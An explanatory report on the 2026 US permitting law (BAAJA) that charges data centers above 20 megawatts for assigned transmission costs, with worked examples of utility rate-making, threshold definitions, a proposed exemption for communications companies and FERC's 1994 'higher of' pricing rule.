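# How the 2026 US permitting law makes data centers over 20 megawatts pay for the grid

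## How grid costs reach a household bill, and what Congress passed

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026 (BAAJA) is a United States law on federal permits for energy projects and other infrastructure. President Donald Trump signed it on December 3, 2026. Most of it concerns environmental reviews and lawsuits. A small part concerns data centers, the buildings full of servers that run websites, business software and AI models, and that part is the subject here. Congress wanted the largest data centers, reportedly those above 20 megawatts, to pay more of what it costs to carry electricity to them, and wanted the money to lower other customers' charges. (A megawatt, or MW, is a unit of power. Here it means the most electricity a site draws at one moment.)

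A data center can change what a family fifty miles away pays for electricity, because the two often buy from the same utility and depend on the same high-voltage lines.

### What a power bill pays for

An electricity bill covers generation, transmission and distribution. Generation is producing the power, at a site such as a gas plant or wind farm. Transmission moves it long distances over high-voltage lines, and distribution carries it the last few miles over local poles and wires. Very large customers sometimes connect directly to the transmission network.

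Delivery is usually a local monopoly, so regulators limit what a utility can charge for it. They work out a revenue requirement: the yearly sum a utility may collect from all its customers to cover its costs and an allowed return. In outline:

revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed rate of return × money still invested in equipment)

The last term pays the utility's lenders and shareholders. The formula also spreads the cost of a new power line over many years. If a utility spends $100 million on a line that will last 40 years, it collects $12 million in the first year: $2.5 million for depreciation, $7.5 million for the return (at 7.5 percent) and perhaps $2 million for taxes and upkeep. The yearly charge falls slowly as the line ages, but customers keep paying for decades, no matter who needed the line.

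Dividing the revenue requirement by expected sales gives a rate. For example, an invented utility sells 2 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year, and one of its households uses 10,300 kWh a year, roughly what an American home uses.

| Part of the bill | Utility's yearly cost | Rate per kWh | Household's monthly charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | $190 million | 9.5 cents | $81.54 |
| Transmission | $50 million | 2.5 cents | $21.46 |
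| Distribution | $100 million | 5.0 cents | $42.92 |
| Total | $340 million | 17.0 cents | $145.92 |

In practice, regulators first split the total cost among classes of customer (households, shops and offices, factories), partly by how much each class uses in the hours when the whole system is busiest, since those hours determine how much equipment the utility has to build. Big customers usually pay a charge based on their own highest draw as well as a charge per kWh. But regulators are still dividing up one total, so if one group pays less of it, another pays more.

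Now a data center that draws 20 MW day and night connects to the invented utility. Serving it takes a $100 million network upgrade, meaning new or enlarged equipment on the shared transmission network, and the transmission cost rises from $50 million to $62 million a year. The data center buys about 175 million kWh a year, so it pays some of the increase, but far from all of it. The transmission rate rises from 2.5 cents to about 2.85 cents per kWh, and the household pays $3 more a month for equipment it didn't need.

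If the upgrade costs $20 million instead, the yearly cost rises to only $52.4 million, the new sales more than cover the increase, and the household saves almost 80 cents a month. The break-even point is an upgrade of about $36 million. A new data center can therefore raise or lower its neighbors' bills, depending on how much equipment it needs for each unit of power it plans to buy and whether it actually buys that power.

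Regulators have a principle for the expensive case. Cost causation holds that customers should pay the costs that serving them creates, which in the example would put the $12 million a year on the data center and leave the household's transmission charge at $21.46. The trouble starts when somebody has to say what caused what. A bigger line strengthens the network for everyone on it. Perhaps the utility would have needed it in six years anyway, or perhaps three data centers applied in the same month and any two of them would have fit on the old equipment. Much of the argument over data center costs is about cases like these. (One part of it is whether a newcomer should pay the average, or embedded, cost of the whole network or the added, or incremental, cost of its own upgrades.)

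Before BAAJA, utilities had considerable freedom to spread such costs among their customers. When Representatives Josh Riley, a New York Democrat, and Jeff Van Drew, a New Jersey Republican, introduced a bill on the subject, Riley's office said that utilities can pass the cost of grid upgrades for data centers on to ordinary ratepayers. This is a sponsor's argument and leaves out what the $20 million example shows, but it fairly describes what the rules allowed.

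### Two regulators for one bill

Federal and state regulators each set some of the rates behind a household bill. Under the Federal Power Act, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) sets rates for interstate transmission and for wholesale sales, which are sales to utilities and others who resell the power. The Act requires those rates to be "just and reasonable." State utility commissions set retail rates, the prices that final customers pay, and oversee the local distribution wires.

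In much of the country, a regional grid operator runs the transmission network and wholesale markets. The largest, PJM, covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. It owns no power lines. Its staff decide which power plants run from minute to minute, hold the auctions that set wholesale prices, plan new lines, and divide the cost of those lines among the region's utilities under rules approved by FERC. Most of the Southeast and much of the West have no regional operator, so utilities there do these jobs themselves.

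When a company builds a transmission line, FERC approves the rate at which the company recovers its money. The regional grid operator bills the utilities, and each utility asks its state commission for permission to collect its share from customers. FERC can decide, for example, that a utility owes $62 million for transmission this year, but it has traditionally had little say over how much of that the utility collects from homes and how much from data centers. The state commission can decide that split, but it has to accept the $62 million total.

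Anyone who wants data centers to pay more has to choose which of these regulators to work through. Latitude Media, which covers the energy business, compared two bills from the summer of 2026 that took different routes. The GRID Savings Act, written by Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, went through FERC and dealt only with transmission. A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 9340, left FERC out and told state commissions to consider how to make large customers pay for any generation, transmission or distribution upgrade they needed. The House bill could reach more of the costs, but it told the fifty state commissions only to consider such rules, not to adopt them. Heinrich's bill relied on a stronger regulator but covered a smaller part of the household bill ($21 of $146 for the invented utility above).

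A data center's effect on the grid can cross the legal boundary between local wires and transmission lines. According to the findings in another bill before the U.S. Congress, a data center can raise transmission costs even when it has no direct connection to a transmission line. High-voltage lines still have to carry the power that reaches it through local wires.

FERC had already opened an inquiry in June 2026 into whether regional grid operators were allocating upgrade costs fairly, as Marshall (2026) reported in *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*.

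### How big 20 megawatts is

Grist reported a Harvard-led estimate that 403 US data centers use about 82 terawatt-hours (82 billion kWh) a year, as much as nearly 8 million homes (*Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon's electricity use*, 2026). That is roughly 10,300 kWh a year per home, or a steady draw of about 1.2 kilowatts. At that rate, a site drawing 20 MW around the clock would use as much electricity as about 17,000 homes.

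Few data centers use all the grid capacity they reserve, though, because companies keep a margin for maintenance and equipment failures. Government researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that a site typically uses around half of what it reserves, but they warn that good data are scarce. On that basis, a data center with a 20 MW connection uses about as much electricity as 8,500 homes.

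Whether a data center exceeds 20 MW can depend on how its size is measured. The industry sometimes quotes the most power a building's computers are designed to draw, and sometimes the maximum power the whole site has requested from the grid, including cooling and a safety margin.

The Harvard-led figures suggest that 20 MW is not a lot for a data center. Spread evenly over 403 sites, 82 TWh a year is an average draw of about 23 MW each. A few very large sites can raise that average, so it is a poor guide to the median site. Still, a 20 MW threshold would cover many facilities that are not exceptionally large.

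The reported threshold is 20 megawatts, and a big new AI campus can need several hundred. A 500-megawatt campus would be 25 times the threshold and, running constantly, would use as much electricity as about 425,000 homes.

For the country as a whole, the latest official figures come from the same laboratory, which does this work for the Department of Energy. In June 2026 Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026), estimated that data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 percent of all US electricity. Their central forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8 percent, and their full range runs from 9.5 to 15.3 percent. (News stories about BAAJA often give 4.4 percent. That is the laboratory's older estimate, for 2023.)

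Smith and colleagues base their forecast on shipments of servers and AI chips. They estimate how long each machine stays in service and how much power it draws, then add cooling and other overhead. Much of the uncertainty comes from how heavily the machines will be used. If AI servers that answer users' requests are busier, and use more power when idle, than the central case assumes, the 2030 figure rises to 782 TWh with the same equipment installed. If companies install 15 percent fewer AI chips than expected, it falls to 578 TWh. The forecast excludes cryptocurrency mining, although BAAJA reportedly covers crypto mines too.

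On the central forecast, data centers would need connections for about 148,000 MW by 2030, with each year's increase equal to roughly 35 new campuses of 500 MW each. They would still account for only a third of the growth in US electricity use between 2024 and 2030. Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026) reports that the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, counted a record 4,195 billion kWh of total consumption in 2025 and expected 4,271 billion in 2026.

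The strain from data centers is worse in some places than national shares show. In Oregon, Grist reported, data centers went from about 3 percent of the state's electricity use to about 23 percent in a decade, and they account for 96 percent of the growth in its power sales since 2020. Because retail rates differ from one utility to the next, how regulators divide the costs matters much more to a household there than the national 4.7 percent would suggest.

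### How BAAJA became law

BAAJA's four sponsors were the Republican senators Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia and Mike Lee of Utah, and the Democrats Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island. Together they led the Senate's energy and environment committees. They introduced the bill in September 2026. According to MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026), they negotiated the final deal in the weeks before the November midterm elections.

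That timing makes it harder to explain the new rules as Congress's response to being punished by voters over data centers. Power bills were a campaign issue well before anyone voted. Heinrich was pressing the GRID Savings Act during the campaign, and E&E News, in *Heinrich releases data center energy plan*, quoted the senator as saying of rising electricity prices that there was "zero chance that does not resonate with voters." Heinrich opposed a moratorium on new data centers, arguing that developers would build where standards were lowest, and wanted to make them pay instead. Since Heinrich was also one of the four people negotiating BAAJA, it seems likely that the data center rules came into the deal from Heinrich's side, before the election.

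The election made the subject harder to avoid. Anger over data centers and electricity prices helped elect a wave of Democrats who had promised to clamp down on the industry, ABC News reported in *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). Republican leaders wanted to pass the bill before Democrats took control of Congress, while some Democrats wanted to wait until their party was in charge. Oregon's two senators, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, held up the final vote while they pushed for amendments, including a ban on data centers on public lands, but they got none of them.

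The Senate passed the bill on November 19 by 62 votes to 33. Fifteen Democrats voted yes, including their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, and two Republicans voted no. The senators used an unrelated House bill, H.R. 2347, originally called the Survivor Justice Tax Prevention Act. They replaced its text and kept the tax provision in a separate division at the end. The House agreed on December 1 by 249 votes to 176. According to *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (EconoTimes, 2026), 202 Republicans, 46 Democrats and one independent voted yes, so most House Democrats were against it.

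Their objections were mostly to the rest of the bill. It sets a one-year deadline for shorter environmental reviews and a two-year deadline for full ones. Opponents generally have 150 days to challenge an approval in court. It also protects permits already issued, which renewable energy companies wanted, and widens federal power to approve large transmission lines. Environmental groups called the bill a gift to fossil fuels, while business groups and many unions backed it.

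Trump signed the bill at the Interior Department on December 3. Federal agencies will decide what happens next, and Geman (2026), in *Trump signs landmark energy permitting bill into law*, expected lobbyists to fight at those agencies over data center payments, among other issues.

The law makes large data centers responsible for the transmission costs that regulators assign to them and limits how much of those costs can shift to other customers. EconoTimes, a small business news site, reported that the definition covers sites used for AI training and operation, software services and cryptocurrency mining. The summary of Associated Press' *Trump signs permitting reform bill targeting energy costs and project delays* (2026) mentions only "new AI data centers," a narrower group. FERC has 90 days to propose rules on sharing grid costs, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible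 Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). Eligible sites can lower their transmission costs by choosing non-firm service, which allows their supply to be cut when the grid is short of capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Law Requiring Bitcoin Miners and AI Sites to Bear Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). States could use the revenue to reduce existing customers' rates, and utilities would have to report their sales to data centers separately, according to a fact sheet from Heinrich's side that Edwards (2026) summarized in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* after the Senate vote.

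## Which data centers the rules cover

News reports put the law's threshold at 20 megawatts but disagree about what kind of site the law covers. If it exceeded the threshold, a ten-year-old building that runs payroll software for other companies would be covered under EconoTimes' broad description but not under the Associated Press's narrower one.

Neither press summary is detailed enough to show whether the rules cover a data center near the 20 MW threshold. That depends on the exact statutory definition, what the 20 MW measures, whether neighboring buildings count together, and how the rules treat existing sites, expansions and on-site power plants. Earlier documents with the same threshold suggest possible answers, and show that a single word can affect which sites are covered.

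### Where the 20-megawatt line came from

On October 23, 2025, the Energy Department asked FERC to write national rules for connecting very large electricity users to the transmission network. According to the law firm White & Case, the department used Section 403 of its founding statute, which lets it propose a rule that FERC must act on but can decline to adopt. The proposal covered facilities of 20 megawatts or more. They also had to connect directly to the transmission system, according to the law firm Pillsbury, so the proposal excluded data centers of any size that took their power from local distribution wires.

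Energy Secretary Chris Wright's main concern was getting AI companies connected to the grid faster, not household bills. According to Pillsbury, he argued that large data centers were functionally equivalent to wholesale power plants and should be exempt from state jurisdiction. That comparison may explain the 20 MW threshold. FERC's connection rules have used 20 MW to separate large generators from small ones since 2003, so a department that wanted data centers treated like generators could use the existing threshold.

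The request covered all large users, including factories and data centers. According to ENR's *Energy Sector Debates New US Rules*, FERC received nearly 200 conflicting comments and had until April 30, 2026 to finish a rule in an area that states had long regulated. In June, it sent separate orders to the six regional grid operators instead of adopting a national rule. Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom* notes that FERC stopped short of the one-size-fits-all rules the administration had suggested. The operators had 60 days to defend their existing rules or propose new ones.

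By then, Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) had used the same 20-megawatt threshold for a very different purpose. They introduced the *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act* (GRID Act) in February 2026 to guarantee that data centers would not raise consumers' rates, as Axios' *Senate data-center costs bill ignites debate over consequences* (2026) reported. The bill defined a data center as one with "a power demand of 20 megawatts or more." It is unrelated to Heinrich's GRID Savings Act.

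The GRID Act is far harsher than the law Congress passed. New data centers would have to get all their energy, including backup, from sources off the grid. Existing ones could stay connected for ten years if they were certified each year as not raising anyone's rates. An owner whose site did raise rates could qualify by paying credits to offset the increase. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. The bill exempts data centers run by certain federal agencies, or by contractors for them. Edwards reported that Hawley later voted against BAAJA.

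Oregon's POWER Act of 2025 also used a 20 MW threshold, creating a separate class of customer for data centers and crypto miners that use, or could use, more than that. BAAJA's drafters therefore had at least three precedents for the figure. BAAJA's reported scope is closest to that of Oregon's law, since both single out computing and include crypto mines, but this doesn't prove that anyone copied it.

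A site of exactly 20 MW falls under the GRID Act, which covers sites of "20 megawatts or more", but not under BAAJA if, as the press reports, its rule covers only sites above 20 MW. This difference matters because companies tend to order power in round numbers.

### Peak, contract or equipment

A site's size in megawatts can mean its peak demand, its contracted capacity or its equipment rating. Peak demand is the most power the site draws, usually averaged over 15 minutes to an hour. Contracted capacity is the most power its utility has agreed to supply. The equipment rating is the power all the installed equipment could draw if it ran at full power at the same time.

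The power a data center's equipment could draw, the power it contracts for and its peak demand can differ widely. For example, a data center might have equipment that could draw 30 MW, a contract for 24 MW and a peak demand of 17 MW. A 20 MW rule would cover it if based on equipment or contract, but not if based on peak demand. Such gaps are common if Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory is right that data centers typically use around half of the power they reserve.

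Contracted capacity looks like the best measure for a rule about transmission upgrades, because a utility has to build for the power it has promised and knows that figure before construction starts. It can't measure a data center's peak demand until the site is running, and peaks vary, so a site might come under the rules after one hot August and drop out the next year. Equipment ratings change whenever a company replaces its servers, and the utility can't check them from outside the building.

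If the threshold is based on contracted power, a company can also stay under 20 megawatts by requesting less. Regulators might not object much to this, because a company that reserves only what it needs leaves room on the network for others.

Legislators have worded their definitions differently. "Power demand" in the GRID Act could mean either a metered peak or a contracted amount, and the bill has no rule for measuring it. Utah Legislature's *Data Center Definition (proposed)* uses "electrical load capacity," which seems to mean what a site could draw rather than what it does draw. It also counts cooling, fire suppression and backup generation as parts of the data center if they are on site and exist to support the computers, so an owner can't count the servers alone.

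### Four test cases

A site described by its owner as 18 MW may or may not be under the 20 MW line, depending on what the figure measures. If it is the contracted capacity of the whole site, the peak should be no higher, so the site is under the line on both measures. If it is the peak, the contracted capacity is probably larger, and a safety margin of one-eighth is enough to put it above 20 MW. If it covers only the computers, adding 20 percent for cooling and other overhead brings the total to 21.6 MW.

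Two adjoining 15 MW buildings with one owner are harder to classify, because the result depends on whether a "data center" is a building or a site. Neither building reaches 20 MW alone, but together they need 30 MW, which the nearest substation has to supply however they are counted. H.R. 9340, the House bill on state rules for large customers, addresses this directly. According to BTW Media, it would apply to data centers with a combined peak demand of at least 100 MW at a single site or campus.

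The GRID Act has no such provision. It takes its basic definition from a 2007 energy law, which defines a data center as a facility that mainly contains equipment for handling digital information and is either a free-standing structure or part of a larger one. That wording suggests counting each building separately, though "facility" is vague enough to dispute. If BAAJA's definition works the same way, a developer could build a 300 MW campus as twenty 15 MW buildings, each with its own meter and perhaps its own holding company, and try to keep them all outside the rules. A discussion draft from Senator Markey's office would let the Federal Communications Commission add criteria to the draft's definition, including provisions against circumvention.

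An existing 60 MW site that adds 40 MW exceeds the 20 MW threshold on any measure, as does the expansion alone, but it is unclear how much of that capacity the owner would have to pay for. The rules could cover all 100 MW, only the new 40 MW, or none of it if they apply only to new sites. The GRID Act treats any data center that has begun operating as existing, so its owner could apparently expand it and keep the ten-year grace period, provided the yearly certificates continued. Exempting existing sites gives companies a reason to expand them instead of building elsewhere. But if each expansion is assessed separately, an owner can stay under the threshold by adding 19 MW this year and 19 MW the next.

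Read literally, Edwards' summary of the fact sheet from Heinrich's side would let the older part of that site share in savings that its newer competitors pay for. According to the summary, states could use the data center money to cut rates for existing customers, and a data center that has been on the grid since 2018 is an existing customer. *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the consultancy Grid Strategies, instead says the money would reduce transmission charges to "other customers," which presumably leaves out any data center that pays the higher rate.

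Suppose a 300 MW campus has its own gas plant and uses its grid connection only for backup. If the plant is down for 3 percent of the year, about 11 days, the campus draws 300 MW from the grid on those days and nothing the rest of the year. Its average grid draw is only 9 MW, well under the 20 MW line, but its peak is 300 MW. Its grid contract could be for 300 MW, or for much less if the owner is willing to shut down most of the computers when the plant fails.

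A utility that has promised to carry 300 MW at a moment's notice needs lines and transformers for 300 MW, and those cost the same to build whether the campus uses them for 11 days a year or 365, so the campus's average draw is the wrong number to use here. According to Goggin and colleagues, BAAJA makes utilities charge data centers more for transmission service. A campus with no grid connection buys no transmission service and so would pay nothing, but one that buys firm backup for its whole load looks like a large customer. The non-firm service that EconoTimes reported might suit this owner well, since the campus needs the grid only occasionally, though an outage at the gas plant could coincide with a shortage on the network. The GRID Act would forbid the arrangement for a new site, because it requires even backup energy to come from off-grid sources.

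### Who decides the doubtful cases

FERC will get the first chance to fill gaps in the statute. Its proposal is reportedly due within 90 days, which would be about March 3, 2027, if the 90 days began when Trump signed the law. Utilities and regional grid operators would then have to incorporate FERC's decisions into their own transmission rates. State commissions will still decide which customers count as large for retail rates, so a building that one regulator classifies as a large data center could be treated as an ordinary business by the other.

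FERC will have little besides the law's wording to guide it. Earthjustice (2026), an environmental law group that opposed the bill, complained in November that Congress had held no hearings on it and had produced no committee reports clarifying its "very substantial ambiguities." Judges and agencies often consult such records when a definition is unclear. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute merely because it is reasonable. They determine the best reading themselves, unless Congress has left the definition to the agency. An owner of two 15 MW buildings who loses at FERC would therefore have a real chance on appeal.

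### A low line or a high one

Other thresholds range from half the law's reported figure to more than seven times it. The table is a guide to where legislators and regulators think "large" begins, but the rules have different purposes. For example, H.R. 8033, from Representative Greg Landsman, would give FERC authority over retail rates for large data centers, according to the summary at Congress.wiki (2026). The Indiana threshold comes from a single utility's large-load tariff, a state-approved set of rates and contract terms for very large customers.

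| Rule or proposal | Line | How it measures size | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah proposal | 10 MW, with a higher category from 100 MW | Electrical load capacity | Data centers |
| BAAJA, as reported | Above 20 MW | Unclear from press reports | Data centers, reportedly including crypto mines |
| Energy Department request, 2025 | 20 MW | Size of a load connected directly to transmission | All large users |
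| GRID Act | 20 MW or more | "Power demand" | Data centers, except some federal ones |
| Oregon POWER Act, 2025 | Above 20 MW | What a site uses or could use | Data centers and crypto mines |
| Markey draft | Above 50 MW | "Energy demand" | Data centers |
| H.R. 8033 | Above 50 MW | Peak demand | Data centers |
| Indiana Michigan Power tariff | 70 MW at one site, or 150 MW across several | Contracted capacity | All large users |
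| H.R. 9340 | 100 MW or more | Combined peak at one site or campus | Data centers |

Grid operators have their own cutoffs for deciding which new customers need a special connection study. These range from 10 to 75 MW, according to Compute Law Blog.

Lowering the size threshold adds many sites but not necessarily much electricity. In a hypothetical region with ten data centers of 25 MW and two of 300 MW, totaling 850 MW, a 100 MW threshold would cover only two of the twelve sites but 71 percent of the power. A 20 MW threshold would cover all twelve, but the utility would have to do the paperwork for six times as many customers to reach the remaining 29 percent.

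A data center's size doesn't reliably predict how much it costs the grid, which weakens what seems to be a case for a high threshold. A 25 MW data center on a crowded part of the grid can need a bigger upgrade than a 150 MW one beside an old steelworks with spare power lines. The hypothetical utility's 20 MW data center could raise household bills by itself, but a 100 MW threshold would exempt it.

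A low threshold is also harder to avoid. If the rules count buildings separately, a 300 MW campus can get under a 100 MW threshold by splitting into four. To get under a 20 MW threshold, it would have to split into at least 15, and the extra walls, meters and transformers would reduce the savings. The drawback is that a low threshold also covers businesses that people complaining about AI campuses didn't have in mind, which is probably why Congress was considering an exemption within hours of the law's signing.

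### Data centers alone, or every large user

Under the law as reported, the new charges would apply to a 200 MW data center but not to a new 200 MW steel mill, even though the mill can need just as much new transmission equipment. Even a 25 MW data center could face the charges.

Technology companies think this is unfair and say regulators should treat them like other large power users, according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank in Washington, also wants the same rules for all large users. Cost causation, the principle that customers should pay the costs they create, supports this position, since a given load needs the same size transformer whether it comes from furnaces or servers. A rule for every large user would also spare regulators from deciding what counts as a data center, which is difficult for places like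 a research campus with a supercomputer in one wing.

H.R. 9340 originally could have covered any project with a peak demand of 100 MW or more, but in July the House Energy and Commerce Committee narrowed it to data centers and approved it by 52 votes to none. E&E News noted that the change could provoke lawsuits. The Federal Power Act already forbids utilities to give any customer an undue preference, and a data center might argue that a neighboring mill receives one. That argument looks stronger against a utility or a state commission than against BAAJA itself, because Congress can make exceptions to its own statutes.

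The case for singling out data centers rests on how fast they are growing. Representative Tonko's office, promoting another bill on data center costs, cited forecasts that they would use 15 percent of the country's electricity by 2030. That is near the top of the range from Smith and colleagues, but even in their central forecast, data centers, unlike steel mills, would more than double their share in six years. Data centers are also harder for utilities to plan for than factories, because a company can build one faster than a utility can usually build a long transmission line, and may ask several utilities for power before it picks a site.

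The laboratory forecasts that data centers will account for only a third of the growth in US electricity use through 2030, so a rule for them alone leaves out most of the growth. But much of the rest comes from homes, cars and smaller businesses, which a rule for all large users wouldn't cover either. In Oregon, where data centers account for nearly all the recent growth in power sales, the two rules would cover mostly the same customers. The choice between them matters most in places that are also attracting factories, and there the companies have the stronger argument in principle.

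Limiting the rules to data centers was clearly the easier political choice. Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) reported that 71 percent of Americans in its polling would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier. Senators who wanted to show voters they were acting on power bills had little reason to anger steelmakers by covering them too.

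### The bill to exempt communications companies

On December 3, the day Trump signed BAAJA, the Senate passed a second bill that would exempt some data centers from BAAJA's rules. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked for unanimous consent, and no one objected, so the bill passed without a recorded vote. Opponents call it S. 5854 in a draft letter to House leaders, *House Oppose Exemptions to Data Center Ratepayer Protections* (2026), but Johnson (2026) calls it S. 5848 in *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*.

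BAAJA would exempt data centers that mainly provide internet or cable access, telecommunications or other communications services, according to a Bloomberg report that Johnson quotes. They would not have to pay for grid upgrades but would still pay ordinary rates.

The text's backers probably had network companies in mind, though this is a guess based on its wording and history. Senators had originally meant to consider the text as a final technical amendment to BAAJA, before the main vote. A big switching center for phone and internet traffic is full of electronics and needs cooling, so a broad definition of "data center" could easily include it, and its owner might reasonably object to a charge that Congress designed for AI campuses.

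Earthjustice thinks the exemption could reach much further. It covers facilities used primarily for internet access, "information services" and some kinds of internet calling. In an analysis that Johnson quotes, the group said the effect was uncertain but that the exemption could cover all cloud services, companies that run AI models for users (it named Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot), and facilities for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service.

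Earthjustice has a point about "information services," though it has fought BAAJA from the start and has every reason to describe the bill in alarming terms. In federal communications law, the term roughly means offering people a way to store, process or retrieve information over a telecommunications link. Cloud storage and chatbots both fit that description quite well. If the bill uses the term in that sense, the exemption could cover many of the sites that BAAJA's supporters promised to charge. Data centers used for AI training or crypto mining might still have to pay, but the same chips can be used to train a model one week and answer users' questions the next, so someone would have to decide what the building was "primarily" for.

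A court could read the exemption more narrowly, taking the whole list as a description of communications companies and interpreting "information services" accordingly. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that the exemption does not cover cloud computing or AI.

The House may vote on Tuesday, December 8. Its leaders have put the bill on the suspension calendar, a fast track that allows no floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. If 425 members vote, as they did on BAAJA, the bill will need 284 votes. BAAJA got 249, so even if all its supporters vote yes, at least 35 of its opponents will have to join them. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, is urging people to call their representatives and ask them to vote no.

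Some of BAAJA's opponents may be tempted to vote for it, though, because it also protects landowners. Developers of transmission lines would have to keep records of their dealings with landowners and meet basic standards of conduct, and FERC could make them restore land they had damaged. A member who votes against the bill because of the data center exemption would also be voting against those protections. If the bill falls short of two-thirds, House leaders can bring it back under the ordinary rules, which require only a simple majority.

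## How transmission was priced before the law

An exempt data center would keep paying ordinary rates, which follow a policy that FERC adopted in 1994. The policy lets a utility charge a new customer for either a share of the existing network or the upgrades the customer needs, whichever costs more, but not both. Before BAAJA, much of the argument over data centers and transmission was about whether that rule makes sense for a single customer that can use as much power as a city.

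### Embedded and incremental cost

FERC's *Inquiry Concerning the Commission's Pricing Policy for Transmission Services* (1994) defines embedded cost, the cost of the existing network, as a fair return on the equipment's original cost less depreciation, plus upkeep and taxes. This is the transmission part of the revenue requirement. A line that cost $10 million in 1980 is counted at $10 million minus 46 years of depreciation, even if replacing it today would cost five times as much. Dividing the total by the demand on the network gives an average rate, which is usually the same for customers anywhere on the network.

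Incremental cost is the cost of providing additional service, which in practice means the cost of the extra equipment a new customer needs. The usual test is whether the utility would have spent the money "but for" that customer. To find out, engineers model the flow of power with and without the new customer. The answer can vary a great deal with the modeling assumptions, according to *Federal Transmission Pricing Volume 2* (Meyer, Kershaw and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy Grid Strategies. If another applicant nearby drops out, the engineers may have to start again.

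Either cost can be higher. New equipment is expensive compared with a network the utility bought decades ago, and a power transformer costs 77 percent more than it did in 2019, according to Meyer and colleagues. But a customer who connects where the lines have spare capacity may need hardly any new equipment.

### A 500-megawatt example

Suppose a network costs $1,000 million a year and serves 10,000 MW of demand, so that each megawatt costs $100,000 a year. A developer asks for 500 MW for a data center, and the utility works out that it will need upgrades costing $96 million a year. (At the rate in the earlier example, where $100 million of equipment cost $12 million in its first year, that would be about $800 million of equipment.)

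The utility could charge every customer the same average rate. The network now costs $1,096 million and serves 10,500 MW, so the rate rises to about $104,400 per megawatt. The data center pays $52 million for its 500 MW. Everyone else pays $1,044 million, $44 million more than before, because the data center covers only a little over half of the $96 million it added to the network's cost.

The utility could instead charge the data center only the incremental cost. The data center would then pay $96 million for its upgrades and nothing toward the older lines. The other customers would still pay $1,000 million.

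To charge the data center for both the existing network and the upgrades, the utility leaves the upgrades out of the average, so that no one else pays for them, and divides the old $1,000 million among 10,500 MW instead of 10,000. That lowers the rate to about $95,200 per megawatt. The data center pays $48 million for its share of the existing network and $96 million for the upgrades, or about $144 million in all. Everyone else pays $952 million, a saving of $48 million.

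The utility collects $1,096 million each time. Only the split changes.

Suppose the developer picks a site with spare lines, where the upgrades cost $24 million a year instead of $96 million. The table shows both cases, in millions of dollars a year, and adds the "higher of" rule from the 1994 policy.

| Method | Data center, $96 million upgrade | Everyone else | Data center, $24 million upgrade | Everyone else |
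|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average all costs | 52 | 1,044 | 49 | 975 |
| Incremental cost alone | 96 | 1,000 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Higher of the two | 96 | 1,000 | 49 | 975 |
| Upgrades plus a share of the existing network | 144 | 952 | 72 | 952 |

With the cheap upgrade, averaging saves the other customers $25 million instead of hurting them. Charging incremental cost alone becomes the worst method for them, because the data center pays only $24 million for the upgrade and nothing for the old network. The ranking reverses at an upgrade cost of $50 million a year, where each new megawatt costs the same $100,000 to serve as each old one.

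The pricing method also affects how much a developer saves by choosing the good site. Under averaging, the bad site costs the data center only about $3 million a year more than the good one, although it costs the utility $72 million more. Under incremental pricing, the developer pays the full $72 million difference. It also pays the full difference if it is charged for both the incremental cost and a share of the old network, because that share is $48 million at either site.

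### Why FERC would not allow both charges

The rule against charging both grew out of a dispute over a much smaller customer. In March 1991, Pennsylvania Electric Company (Penelec) asked FERC to accept a contract to carry power for Penntech Papers from a new generator to a neighboring utility, according to Judge Randolph's 1993 appeals court opinion. Penelec said this would take up space on its lines that it could otherwise use to import cheap electricity for its own customers. It wanted to charge the embedded rate plus the lost savings, which economists call an opportunity cost.

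FERC refused to let Penelec charge both the embedded rate and the lost savings, because it considered them two ways of valuing the same space on the same lines. A garage owner can price a parking space by what it cost to build or by what another driver would pay, but a customer charged the sum would be paying for the space twice. FERC allowed Penelec to charge whichever was higher, and the court upheld that decision.

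The same rule applied if a utility expanded its network instead of giving up imports. It could charge the embedded cost or the incremental cost of the expansion, whichever was higher. The logic is less obvious here, because the incremental cost pays for equipment that didn't exist before. A New Jersey utility, Public Service Electric and Gas, soon proposed to charge for both, according to the trade journal article *FERC examines transmission access pricing policies*. When FERC held it to the higher figure, the utility objected that new customers would be using the existing grid for free. FERC denied this, according to *The FERC affirms transmission access pricing polices*.

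FERC made this its general policy in October 1994. It said it could not justify prices that recover "two measures of a single cost," and that charging both rates for the same service over the same facilities was neither fair nor efficient. The "higher of" rule was meant to protect a utility's existing customers from harm, give outsiders the lowest reasonable price based on cost, and keep transmission owners from exploiting their monopoly.

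The rule meets the first aim in both halves of the table because the other customers never pay more than the original $1,000 million. FERC's point about efficiency also has some merit. If a company would pay up to $120 million a year for transmission and serving it costs $96 million, a $144 million bill drives away a customer that could have covered the whole cost of the new equipment.

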